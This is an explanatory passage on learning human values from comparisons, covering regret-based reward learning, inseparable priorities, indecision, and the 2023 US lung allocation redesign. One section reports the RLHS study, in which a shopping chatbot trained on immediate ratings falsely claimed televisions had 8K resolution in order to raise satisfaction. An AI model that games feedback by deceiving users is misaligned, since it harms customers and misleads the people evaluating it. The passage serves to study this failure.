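In one example, a system loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The system loses two points in both clips, so a person who compared only the totals would have no preference. But the system that went the wrong way has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4, while the other's is 0. In another example, one car is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet,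 and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points so far, but most people would say it was driven better.

When Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a simple grid-based driving task, regret predicted the choices better than total reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to behavior that served people's interests better.

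A judgment of regret depends on where a decision leads as well as on what the person wants. This is the same mixture as in the survey about Ruth and Daniel. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens when developers treat such judgments as pure statements of goals. They call the quantity behind them the *optimal advantage*:

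advantage of a decision = expected total after making it − expected total after making the best decision

Both totals assume that every later decision is the best one available. The best decision has an advantage of zero, and the others have negative advantages. In the heart example, giving the heart to the O patient has an advantage of 18 − 18 = 0, and giving it to the AB patient has an advantage of 12.7 − 18 = −5.3. Someone who knew only these two numbers could pick the right patient but could not work out how the respondent valued a life-year, because both numbers already include the chances of a later heart.

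Knox and colleagues found that the mistake often does less harm than one might expect. If developers learn the advantages exactly and use them as rewards, the best decision in every situation has a reward of zero and all others have negative rewards, so the system still makes the best decisions. They think this may help explain why RLHF works well in practice even when its assumptions about people are wrong.

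Developers learn the advantages only approximately, so the best decision's advantage may come out slightly above or below zero. These small errors can change the system's behavior a great deal. If the advantages in a series of steps that leads back to the same place add up to more than zero, the system can raise its score without limit by repeating those steps. If every such loop has a negative total, the system will try to finish the task even when continuing would be better.

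Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid-based tasks, using computer-generated preferences. They compared systems that used the learned advantages as rewards with systems that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the loop totals correctly predicted which system would do better. Adding examples of what happens after a task has ended, where every step earns zero, reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

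Taking the action with the highest advantage means using people's judgments directly as advice on what to do. Freedman and colleagues did something similar when they used survey scores to break ties between patients. This can be sensible if the people answering understand the likely results of each decision, as an experienced transplant surgeon might. It's much harder to justify if they know only a patient's age, drinking habits and cancer history.

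Advice on decisions can also go out of date while people's goals stay the same. Suppose the supply of type O hearts improves, and the O patient's chance of a later transplant rises from 30 to 95 percent. Giving today's heart to the AB patient would now produce 10 + 0.95 × 9 = 18.55 expected life-years, compared with 18 for giving it to the O patient. A designer who knew that people wanted life-years could redo the calculation, but one who had recorded only that they put the O patient first would need a new survey.

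Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or the way a question is presented could influence which they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this by training participants or rewording the question, and both changed how people chose. In a survey about patients, the same person could therefore give different answers when asked who should get the heart and when asked which choice would lead to better results.

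### Feedback after the consequences

Another way to reduce the influence of beliefs is to ask people for their opinion after they have seen what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with chatbots that help people shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution but have to rely on the chatbot to find out which models have it. Developers commonly collect a rating at the end of the conversation, when the customer still doesn't know whether the advice was good.

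The researchers trained small open language models in two ways. One version learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after a simulation had shown what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. A larger language model played the customer and gave the feedback, with 10,000 training comparisons in each setting.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose during training while customers' results got worse. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did. The version trained on feedback given after the outcome correctly said that none did.

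Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online, 20 for each of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, half used one version and half used the other. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
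|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The measure of actual benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

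This experiment is useful here because the researchers told buyers what they needed, so the buyers' goals stayed the same throughout and only their knowledge changed between the two ratings. Learning the outcome lowered their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback by more than a point. Before that, the two chatbots had almost identical ratings, even though one was giving far worse advice.

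The effect is probably larger than it would be in a survey about patients. Training had pushed the chatbot to make whatever claims earned high ratings, even false ones. Nobody adjusts the descriptions of transplant candidates to please respondents, so respondents' mistakes are less likely to lean so strongly in one direction. It is also easier to tell people whether a television has 8K resolution than what will happen to a waiting list. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

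They also argue that simulated outcomes can be useful even if they are imperfect, as long as the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, because the chatbot then gains nothing by misleading the customer. An allocation system needs a more accurate simulation, since errors in simulating the waiting list can lead an optimizer to choose a bad policy even when the goal is right.

### When choices between cases do reveal values

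Decision-level comparisons can reveal people's values if researchers know what respondents believe each decision will lead to. The simplest way to arrange this is to state the consequences in the question. Suppose a survey explains that giving the heart to the 62-year-old in intensive care, and not to the 35-year-old at home, would mean 0.7 fewer expected deaths but three fewer life-years, after allowing for later offers. If Ruth accepts this and still chooses the 62-year-old, then 0.7w₁ must be greater than 3w₂, so avoiding a death must be worth more than about 4.3 life-years to her. Researchers can narrow the range of possible values by varying the numbers, as long as some pairs require her to trade one result for the other.

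The forecast doesn't have to be right for this to work, as long as Ruth believes it. It must be accurate when researchers don't know what respondents believe and use their own predictions instead. Suppose the researchers know that putting the AB patient first results in 5.3 fewer life-years, but a respondent who saw only the immediate gains of 10 and 9 chooses that patient. The researchers would have to conclude that this person doesn't care about life-years or would give them up for something else, even though the person chose that patient to gain more life-years.

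Knox and colleagues prove more generally that, in reward learning, unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret let researchers recover a reward function that leads to the same best policies as the people's own. But the regret model assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which Knox and colleagues note is less likely when people lack expertise in the area. So the proof is most useful when the respondents are experts, or when the task is simple enough for anyone to see where a decision leads.

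The effects of decisions also have to add up across cases. A hospital might have plenty of two treatments, one safer and one that adds more years of life on average. What it gives one patient then doesn't affect the others, so total deaths or life-years are the sum over all patients. If people know the risks, their choices for individual patients show how they would trade deaths against life-years for the whole hospital. But this works only for people who value the total itself. Someone who also cares how the benefits are divided between rich and poor patients can't express that by judging one patient at a time.

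Hearts don't meet this condition, because giving one to the AB patient changes who needs the next. Researchers could account for this by following each choice through to its end and including everyone it affects. In the models that Knox and colleagues studied, judging decisions is equivalent to judging results when both samples start from the same situation, run until the task is over and involve no chance. For a transplant system, that would mean comparing two complete histories of the same waiting list, which is close to comparing outcomes.

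## Which values disappear when cases are judged one at a time?

Telling respondents the outcome of each choice deals with the problem of not knowing what outcomes they expect, but their answers still don't reveal some of their values. Suppose ten donor organs become available over a year. For each organ, a patient from group X who would gain ten years of life competes with a patient from group Y who would gain nine. Nadia knows these numbers. She wants the organs to add as many years as possible, but she also thinks at least three of the ten should go to group Y.

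Nadia would happily give three of the ten organs to group Y and seven to group X, even though this would add 97 life-years instead of the 100 gained by giving them all to X. But in a survey, she considers one organ at a time, and each time the X patient would gain more. She has no reason to make any one organ part of Y's three. If she picks X ten times, a designer will conclude that X should always come first, and group Y will get nothing.

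Many people seem to hold views like Nadia's. *One and done?*, an article about repeat transplants, describes a US survey on how to allocate donor livers. Respondents preferred patients with better prognoses, but fewer than one in five seemed willing to give no livers to people who needed a second transplant.

There is also evidence that people choose differently when they choose one at a time. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020), in *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, ran six experiments on hiring with 3,509 participants. People selecting a single group member were less likely than people selecting several to pick someone whose gender would make the group more diverse. Nadia's concern is also about the make-up of a group, though hiring differs from organ allocation.

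### Preferences about a whole rule

Flanigan and Si modeled this problem mathematically. In their model, *F* is a decision rule, or policy. A *priority* is a way of ranking complete rules from better to worse, represented by a utility *u*(*F*). A person can have several priorities, with weights that sum to 1.

To work out what a priority implies for one survey question, take two rules that differ only in that case, where one chooses *y* and the other *y*′. The gap between them is

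Δ = *u*(*F* with *y* in this case) − *u*(*F* with *y*′ in this case)

A priority is *perfectly separable* if this gap is the same whatever *F* does in the other cases. Maximizing life-years is an example, because giving an organ to X instead of Y adds one year regardless of where the other nine organs go. A priority is *inseparable* if *y* is better by that priority under some versions of the rule and *y*′ is better under others.

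Nadia's minimum of three falls between these definitions. Giving Y an organ never makes the minimum harder to meet, but it determines whether the minimum is met only if exactly two of the other nine organs go to Y. That happens in 36 of the 512 ways to divide those nine between the groups.

A respondent has to combine all these possibilities into one answer, and Flanigan and Si allow many ways of doing this, including a simple average. If Nadia averages, the minimum counts for 36/512, or about 7 percent, of its full value when she considers a single organ. Suppose she thinks meeting it is worth *V* life-years. She will choose Y only if 0.07*V* exceeds the one year she gives up, which requires *V* to be above about 14. Meeting the minimum means giving up three life-years in total, so if *V* is between 3 and 14, she wants a seven-three split but picks X every time. If *V* is above 14, she picks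 Y every time, and the resulting rule gives X nothing.

Real respondents probably don't calculate averages. Nadia might keep count during the survey and choose Y in three of the ten questions. A Bradley-Terry model would then give the two groups scores in a ratio of 7 to 3, and a rule that always picks the higher score would still give X all ten organs. A lottery with those odds would give Y three organs on average, but fewer than three about 38 percent of the time.

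### Three priorities that depend on other cases

Flanigan and Si give three examples of inseparable priorities. *Egalitarianism* ranks rules by how much the worst-off person gets in the long run. *Proportionality* ranks them by how close each group's share is to its target, using the sum of the squared differences. *Equal treatment* measures how often a rule makes the same decision in two cases that differ only in a protected trait, such as the patient's race.

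In the smallest useful example, a rule distributes two equally valuable goods between two people, *a* and *b*. There are four possible rules.

| Who gets the first and second good | Egalitarianism | Proportionality, target 50/50 | Proportionality, target 60/40 in favor of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a* | 0 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| *b*, *a* | 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| *b*, *b* | 0 | −0.50 | −0.72 |

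An egalitarian should give the first good to *a* if the second goes to *b*, and to *b* if the second goes to *a*. In each case, this raises the score from 0 to 1. The reasons for choosing *a* and *b* balance exactly, and Flanigan and Si call a priority like this *perfectly inseparable*. Proportionality with equal targets is also perfectly inseparable.

Equal treatment can also disappear. Suppose two patients differ only in race, and each competes with the same third patient in a separate case. The rule treats them equally if both win or both lose. By that standard, whether the first should win depends entirely on whether the second does, and someone asked only about the first patient can't take that into account.

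The balance isn't always this exact. Flanigan and Si prove that egalitarianism is inseparable in a broad class of allocation problems with three or more recipients, but they demonstrate perfect inseparability, a stronger condition, in small examples.

### What no number of comparisons can reveal

The Bradley-Terry model and its relatives are a special case of this framework, in which every priority is perfectly separable and people can always choose. Under those conditions, choices about single cases contain enough information to find the best rule.

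The main theorem shows what happens when some priorities are perfectly inseparable. Let κ(*q*) be the net weight of a person's reasons for *y* over *y*′ in question *q*. The probability of choosing *y* is *h*(βκ(*q*)), where *h* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and β measures how consistently the person follows their reasons. Now take a person *M* with some perfectly inseparable priorities, and a person *M*′ who lacks them but is otherwise the same, with the remaining weights scaled up to sum to 1. For every question about a single case,

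κ<sub>M</sub>(*q*) = *c* × κ<sub>M′</sub>(*q*)

where *c* is a positive number that stays the same for all questions. A smaller *c* has the same effect as a smaller β, so *M* looks just like a less consistent version of *M*′. A designer who assumes separability will fit the answers perfectly and find no sign that anything is missing.

Even a designer who suspects that such a priority exists can't recover its weight. Any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits the answers equally well, no matter how many times the designer asks every possible question.

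Suppose a respondent puts 0.9 of the weight on egalitarianism and 0.1 on helping family, and *a* is a relative. Giving one good to each person scores 0.95, giving both to *a* scores 0.1, and giving both to *b* scores 0. But egalitarianism cancels out in each question, so the respondent favors *a* both times. The fitted rule therefore gives both goods to *a* and scores 0.1 instead of 0.95. The more weight the respondent puts on egalitarianism, the closer the rule's score gets to 0, the worst possible.

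The theorem's most debatable assumption is that people give no special attention to any particular version of the rest of the rule. Keswani and colleagues, for example, asked their interviewees to make individual decisions while keeping in mind that they were also recommending future policy. An interviewee might then assume that the rest of the policy resembles the current system, or that one group usually loses out, and a concern for equality would affect the answer. But the designer would have to know what each respondent had assumed, which is much like having to know their beliefs about medical outcomes.

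### Priorities that come out distorted

When the reasons on each side don't balance exactly, an inseparable priority does influence people's answers, but a designer can misread it, as the last column of the table shows. With a 60/40 target, the best rules give one good to each person. If the second good goes to *b*, giving the first to *a* improves the score by 0.70. If the second goes to *a*, giving the first to *b* improves it by 0.30. On average, giving the first good to *a* scores 0.20 higher, and the same is true for the second good. The respondent therefore favors *a* in both questions, and a designer who assumes separability concludes that *a* should get both goods.

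The same thing can happen with the ten organs. Suppose Nadia wants Y to get as close as possible to 30 percent and doesn't care about life-years. Giving Y this organ helps if Y has two or fewer of the other nine, and hurts if Y has three or more. Y has three or more in 466 of the 512 possible divisions. If she averages over all 512, she leans toward X on every organ, so her answers become evidence that Y should get no organs, even though she wants Y to have a fair share.

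Sometimes no separable model can reproduce people's answers. For example, people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because their reasons depend on the rest of the rule. Flanigan and Si suggest this dependence as one possible explanation for answers that look inconsistent. Collecting more answers to the same questions wouldn't improve the fit.

### When people are unable to choose

In the second part of their work, Flanigan and Si turn from inseparability to a different difficulty. A person choosing between two options can be undecided for two reasons. They may have strong reasons on both sides (*conflict*), as when a runaway trolley could hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers, or no strong reason on either side (*indifference*), as when it could hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

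The model keeps the reasons for each option separate and uses two thresholds to determine when a person is undecided. In this example, both are 0.25. If the reasons for A add up to 0.45 and those for B to 0.40, the difference of 0.05 is less than a quarter of the total of 0.85, so the person is in conflict. If the reasons add up to 0.06 and 0.01, the difference is again 0.05, but the total is below 0.25, so the person is indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the two situations as identical.

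To see how common indecision is, Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues for signs such as hedging, changing one's mind mid-sentence and discomfort with having to choose. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight did so in at least two of their three comparisons. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These counts may overstate indecision, because the criteria were broad (even "I think maybe" counted as hedging) and the interviews included deliberately difficult cases. But participants in the kidney experiments in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) also often chose not to decide when given that option.

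When people are forced to choose, how they do so affects what a designer learns. Flanigan and Si simulated people who judged candidates by five features, using 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights and thresholds of 0.25. A learning program fitted the Bradley-Terry model to their choices. All the priorities were separable, so any errors came from the forced choices. The table shows losses as percentages of the difference in utility between good and bad choices.

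| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst loss on a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important feature that clearly favors one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, which is good news for designers who mainly care about typical decisions. The weights were less accurate, with errors between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible error. People who followed their most important feature exaggerated its weight, adding 0.13 on average. Those who picked candidates like themselves shifted the weights toward their own traits in 35 of 40 runs. A committee that published such weights as a statement of public values would misreport those values, even if the rule usually made good choices.

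### Letting people say they are undecided

One remedy is to add an "I can't decide" option, which also reduced the number of questions needed in the simulations. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used undecided answers brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014. It was 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers, and 0.16 when the simulated people were forced to choose, even though they chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

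Indecision is informative because it shows that the reasons are close to balanced. In the earlier example with life-years and fairness, choosing option B showed only that life-years deserved more than two-thirds of the weight, while a tie would have shown that they deserved about two-thirds. Discarding undecided answers biases the sample by removing the most closely balanced cases.

Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference to the speed of learning. The distinction may still matter, because indifference shows where a group can compromise easily and conflict shows where a decision is morally difficult.

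The advantage over forced choices disappeared when the thresholds were so high that the simulated people were undecided most of the time. Flanigan and Si also warn that real people might use the undecided option to avoid thinking, whereas the simulated people reported indecision accurately apart from some random noise. The program chose each question to be as informative as possible, so the savings could be smaller with a fixed or random list of questions.

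The heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues had a similar option, "too close to call." In 260 test questions at the end of the study, the 26 participants chose it only 12 times. They may have found most outcome comparisons easy enough to answer, or they may have felt they ought to choose. The answer also doesn't show whether a person is torn between saving more lives and helping disadvantaged patients or sees little difference between the options.

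### What an outcome profile can and can't show

If Nadia compared outcomes, she could state her preference in one answer. Given a choice between 100 life-years with no organs for Y and 97 life-years with three organs for Y, she would choose the second. Each option describes the results of a whole rule, so she wouldn't have to guess what happens in other cases. Flanigan and Si make the same point about earlier research in which people chose directly among a few policies, and say that choosing this way removes the possibility of inseparability.

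Her preference can still get lost when a designer turns her answers into a formula. A linear utility for this example would be

U = *w*₁ × life-years + *w*₂ × organs for Y

Moving one organ from X to Y always changes U by *w*₂ − *w*₁. The best policy therefore moves all ten organs if that change is positive and none if it is negative. No pair of weights makes moving exactly three organs the single best policy.

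This is less of a problem when cases differ, as they do in practice. Suppose the Y patients would gain between one and ten months less than their rivals, with a different gap for each organ. A weight that values an organ for Y at 3.5 months then moves exactly three organs to Y patients. But if next year's gaps run from four to 13 months, the same weight moves none. A designer who wants to guarantee the minimum would have to add it as a constraint or use a nonlinear utility function.

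Target shares are also hard to express this way. The heart study's profiles include transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, but its weights can't be negative, so a higher rate never lowers the score. A respondent therefore can't express the view that one group should have 30 percent of the hearts and no more. An egalitarian could ask for the profiles to include the lowest chance of a transplant in any group, since an average can rise while the worst-off group falls further behind.

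Equal treatment is harder because two rules can produce identical totals and treat people very differently. Suppose four patients would each gain the same number of years from a new heart: a woman and a man who have waited two years, and a woman and a man who have waited one. Each competes for a different heart with one rival, who would gain just as many years. One rule gives hearts to the two who have waited longer. Another gives them to the woman who has waited two years and the man who has waited one. Under both rules, one woman and one man get hearts, two of the rivals get the other two, and total life-years are the same. But at each waiting time, only the first rule treats the woman and the man alike.

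These rules look the same in a profile that lists only life-years and transplants by sex. Designers could run each rule on pairs of patient records that differ only in sex and add to the profile how often the decisions match. That number describes how the rule behaves rather than what happens to patients, so designers who list only outcomes are likely to overlook it.

### Asking for the priorities themselves

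Flanigan and Si propose *priority-aware learning*, in which people first describe in their own words how a rule should and shouldn't behave. The designer turns each statement into a utility function over whole rules, then uses comparisons to learn how much weight to give each one. People also explain their choices, and if they mention a new priority, the designer adds it and reinterprets the earlier answers.

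A designer who knows the list of priorities can calculate what each one implies for a given question, so every answer narrows the range of possible weights. In the 60/40 example, a designer who knew that the respondent cared about proportionality would not conclude from two answers in favor of *a* that the respondent wanted *a* to get everything.

Translating words into formulas leaves room for error. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule should do so in as many cases as possible, or that it must do so in every case. Flanigan and Si argue that exact numbers matter less than including the right priorities. They suggest that designers keep several interpretations open and ask people more questions when the difference would affect the rule. They leave how best to ask people for their priorities to future studies.

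Comparisons of single cases can't reveal how much weight a person gives to perfectly inseparable priorities, even when the designer knows what those priorities are. For example, an egalitarian could say that equality matters, but the designer would have to ask about whole rules or their results to find out how much the person would give up for it.

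## What did the redesign of US lung allocation show about weighting factors and predicting results?

The people who designed the current US rule for allocating lungs began with attribute weighting and later compared the predicted results of different weights. The rule took effect on March 9, 2023, so there are also records of what happened to patients under it.

Lungs came first in a plan to put every organ under one framework, called continuous distribution. OPTN started work on it in 2019, according to *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN. OPTN (2022) reported 431 participants in a public weighting exercise for kidneys. The exercise for hearts followed two years later.

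### One score for every candidate

The old lung rule divided candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as whether they were inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital. The new rule ranks candidates by a composite allocation score, like the one proposed for hearts:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

Each r is a rating from 0 to 1 on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The weights sum to 100.

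Medical urgency depends on how long the candidate would probably survive without a transplant over the next year. Candidate biology reflects how hard it is to find a compatible donor, and placement efficiency favors candidates near the donor hospital. The other attributes are expected survival after a transplant, being under 18, and having donated an organ.

Designers therefore have to choose a rating scale for each attribute as well as a weight. OPTN's lung committee built the scales from clinical evidence and asked the transplant community for its views on the weights.

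### From opinions to percentages

The committee collected these views with the analytic hierarchy process, the method OPTN later used for hearts. Participants compared attributes in pairs and rated how much more one mattered than the other, all else being equal, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a participant says that urgency is twice as important as survival after a transplant, survival is three times as important as distance, and urgency is six times as important as distance. If distance gets one share, survival gets three and urgency gets six. That makes ten shares, so the weights are 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for survival and 0.1 for distance.

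These answers are consistent because 2 × 3 = 6. If the participant had said that urgency was only four times as important as distance, no set of weights would match all three answers. The usual calculation would then give compromise weights of about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. With six attributes there are 15 pairs to compare, so few people are likely to be perfectly consistent.

Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reported responses from 196 people, who took an average of eight minutes to complete the exercise. Transplant hospital staff made up 44 percent of respondents, and a patient group that included relatives and living donors made up 31 percent. Only 5 percent, or about ten people, described themselves as general public or "other."

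For comparison, a research firm estimated the weights implicit in the old rule from records of how that rule had ranked candidates. The committee's members also completed the exercise, discussed the results and then repeated it. The table shows their final answers, from a presentation by OPTN (2021), along with the weights in the 2023 rule. In the public column, six groups of participants count equally. All figures are rounded percentages.

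| Attribute | Old rule (estimated) | Public exercise | Committee's final answers | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| Past organ donor | none | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The groups disagreed about some attributes. Staff of organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors, ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. But all the groups wanted survival after a transplant to count for more, relative to urgency, than it did under the old rule.

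Participants could also comment on their answers, and some comments were forecasts. One person who favored placement efficiency expected it to reduce the number of wasted organs. Another, who favored urgency, thought distance would matter less as machines for preserving lungs outside the body became more common. They gave opposite answers, but they might have agreed about the goal and disagreed about logistics.

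Comments on children were similarly mixed. One participant wanted to favor them because they have lived fewer years, and another because they have more years to gain. The second reason depends on how well children do after a transplant. When the committee discussed this question, staff from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyzes national transplant data, said that about half of lung recipients under 18 survive for five years. That figure might have changed the second participant's answer, but it doesn't affect the first participant's reason.

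### How much urgency, and how much distance?

Asking whether urgency matters more than distance leaves out how much the candidates differ on each. Someone might send a lung 50 miles farther to reach a candidate who has one month to live rather than two, but not 3,000 miles farther. Adding "everything else equal" to the question doesn't solve this, because it doesn't specify the size of either difference.

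A weight is also ambiguous until designers state the range of the rating scale. Suppose distance has a weight of 10, and points fall steadily from 10 at zero miles to 0 at the end of the scale. If the scale ends at 500 miles, being 100 miles closer is worth 2 points. If it ends at 5,000 miles, the same 100 miles are worth 0.2 points. A participant who says distance deserves 10 percent of the weight could be asking for either rule.

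The old rule's 81 percent weight for nearness, for example, depends on the range of distances considered. Alcorn explains that the figure comes from comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than lungs might feasibly travel. Over shorter distances, nearness still had the largest weight, but far less than 81 percent. As a rough calculation, if points fall steadily with distance, the first 1,000 miles account for 81 × 1,000 / 4,415, or about 18 points, and the other attributes account for 19. On a scale that stopped at 1,000 miles, nearness would have a weight of about 18 / (18 + 19), or 49 percent, yet the rule would rank candidates within that distance exactly as before.

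Survival after a transplant raised the same difficulty. The exercise defined it as survival for one year, but many participants commented on longer periods. Committee members answered with one year in mind and said they would have answered differently about long-term survival. The committee's chair observed that almost all recipients survive the first year, so candidates differ little on this measure.

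The final rule uses five-year survival instead. If the two scales had equal weights and awarded points evenly for each day, one day less of expected survival on the waiting list would count as much as five extra days after a transplant. On a one-year scale, it would count as much as one extra day. So the 25 points in the last column of the table can't be compared directly with the 19 in the public column.

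Staff at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit operating OPTN, gave the committee a way to avoid this problem by converting the weights into exchange rates. Each rate is the amount of one factor that offsets a given amount of another in the score. A meeting summary from OPTN (2020) includes these rates, in nautical miles.

| Change in a candidate's prospects | Old rule | Committee's first answers | Public exercise |
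|---|---|---|---|
| One day less of expected survival on the waiting list | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more of expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

The 27.2 means that the public's weights would send a lung about 27 miles farther to reach a candidate with one day less to live. A weight of 18 spread over 365 days is about 0.05 points per day, and a weight of 10 spread over 5,000 miles is 0.002 points per mile, so a day is worth roughly 25 miles. The actual scales aren't perfectly linear, which accounts for some of the difference between 25 and 27.2.

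One member found the exchange rates for distance unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. UNOS staff had considered a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose between more detailed scenarios, but decided against it because they thought such experiments work less well with patients. Some patients found even the less detailed exercise stressful and felt they were playing God.

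An exchange rate has the same meaning whatever scale designers use, which solves the problem of ranges. But it still describes the means of allocation rather than the results. Designers who know that a day is worth 27 miles can't tell from that alone how many people will die on the waiting list or how far the average lung will travel.

### Choosing weights by what they would do

The committee first followed its usual procedure, picking four sets of weights and having SRTR simulate how lungs would be distributed under each. Three of the sets gave nearness a weight of 6 or 11 percent, fairly close to the committee's own answers, and the fourth gave it 40 percent. The simulations showed the results for those weights but not for any in between.

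A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with UNOS, filled the gap. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe a procedure that reverses the usual order. People first discuss which results they want, and a computer then looks for weights that produce them. In one version, the problem is

minimize deaths(w₁, …, w₆)

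subject to several limits. The gaps in transplant rates between age groups, sexes, height groups and blood types can't be larger than under the old rule, and the median distance a lung travels can't be longer. Children's transplant rate must be at least (1 + α) times its old level. The designer chooses α, so an α of 0.1 would require an increase of 10 percent.

Solving this directly would take too long, because the simulator has to run every time the computer tries new weights. The team therefore simulated a random sample of weights in advance and fitted a simple formula for each result, such as

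deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + … + β₆w₆ + γ

The β's estimate how deaths change with each weight, and γ is a constant. This formula looks like the linear utility from the heart study, but it predicts results instead of scoring them. The computer can solve the problem in seconds with these formulas. By changing one limit and solving it again, the team could draw a curve showing how much of one result people would have to give up for another.

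The team also built a dashboard where users could enter their own targets. In one example, a user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median distance of no more than 200 nautical miles, and no drop in the transplant rate for children under 12. The computer returns a set of weights that lowers deaths in the simulation from 1,077 to 932. If no weights can meet all the targets, it finds the weights that come closest.

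One curve plotted deaths on the waiting list against the distance lungs travel. As the weight on nearness fell to about 10 percent, lungs traveled farther and deaths dropped steeply. Below 10 percent, distance kept growing but hardly any more deaths were prevented. The curve bent at about the same weight when the team replaced distance with transport costs or the share of lungs that would have to fly. At a meeting described by OPTN (2021), the committee asked SRTR to simulate weights of 10, 15 and 20 percent. The committee eventually chose 10.

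A bend like this makes it easier for people with different values to choose the same weight. Suppose that before the bend, each extra 100 miles of distance prevents 40 deaths a year, and after it only 4. Anyone who would accept 100 more miles to prevent 40 deaths, but not to prevent 4, will stop at the bend. The members didn't need to agree on exactly how many miles a life is worth, and nobody had to measure it. On a smoother curve, small differences in their values would have led them to different weights.

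The results for children show more directly how people can misjudge the weight needed to achieve a goal. In their own exercise, committee members had given being under 18 a weight of 31 percent. OPTN (2021) records that the MIT team then showed them how children's transplant rates and deaths changed with the weight, and both leveled off above about 15 percent. A member asked whether the earlier weight of about 30 percent, which put all children first, was higher than necessary. The team confirmed that 15 to 20 percent would have much the same effect. The committee chose 20 percent because it had learned that a smaller weight would do, though someone comparing only the two weights might think it had come to care less about children.

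Another member asked whether the committee could depart from the results of the weighting exercise and was told that the exercise was one piece of evidence among several. The final rule therefore combined two formats, with attribute weighting supplying a starting point and comparisons of predicted results narrowing the choice. Nearly 200 people weighted attributes, but it was the committee that examined the curves and chose between the results.

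Papalexopoulos and colleagues say that debating outcomes is usually more intuitive than debating weights, and that their analysis made a potentially contentious discussion collegial. They were describing their own project, and they had no comparison committee that worked without the curves.

Their predictions also had limits. They came from a simulator that used patient and donor data from 2009 to 2011. SRTR staff also warned the committee that hospitals might change which offers they accept under a new rule, which is hard to model.

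### A prediction that went wrong

The committee also used predictions to decide how much blood type should count. The blood type rules for hearts also apply to lungs, so type O candidates can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all lung donors. Type B candidates can accept lungs from 62 percent of donors, and type A candidates from 86 percent.

The old rule generally offered lungs to candidates with the donor's own blood type before other compatible candidates, which reserved most type O lungs for type O patients. The new rule dropped this preference so that very urgent candidates of other types could get type O lungs sooner. To compensate, type O candidates would get some extra points.

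The MIT team's analysis suggested keeping those points low. As the weight on candidate biology increased, type O patients got more transplants and everyone else got fewer, which widened the gap between blood types. The team raised the possibility of setting the weight to zero. Some members worried that type O candidates would then have no protection while competing with everyone else for type O lungs. They settled on a small weight of 5 each for blood type, height, and antibodies that make a match harder to find.

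*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains that the committee had considered giving blood type more weight. But SRTR's 2021 simulations predicted that the transplant rate for type O candidates would rise under every version of the new rule, in which case extra points would create an unfair advantage. The committee left the weight at 5 and decided to monitor the number of transplants for each blood type.

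A weight of 5 sounds like up to 5 points, but no candidate could get anywhere near that. The rating depended on *x*, the share of donors whose blood type the candidate can't accept:

rating = (100ˣ − 1) / 99

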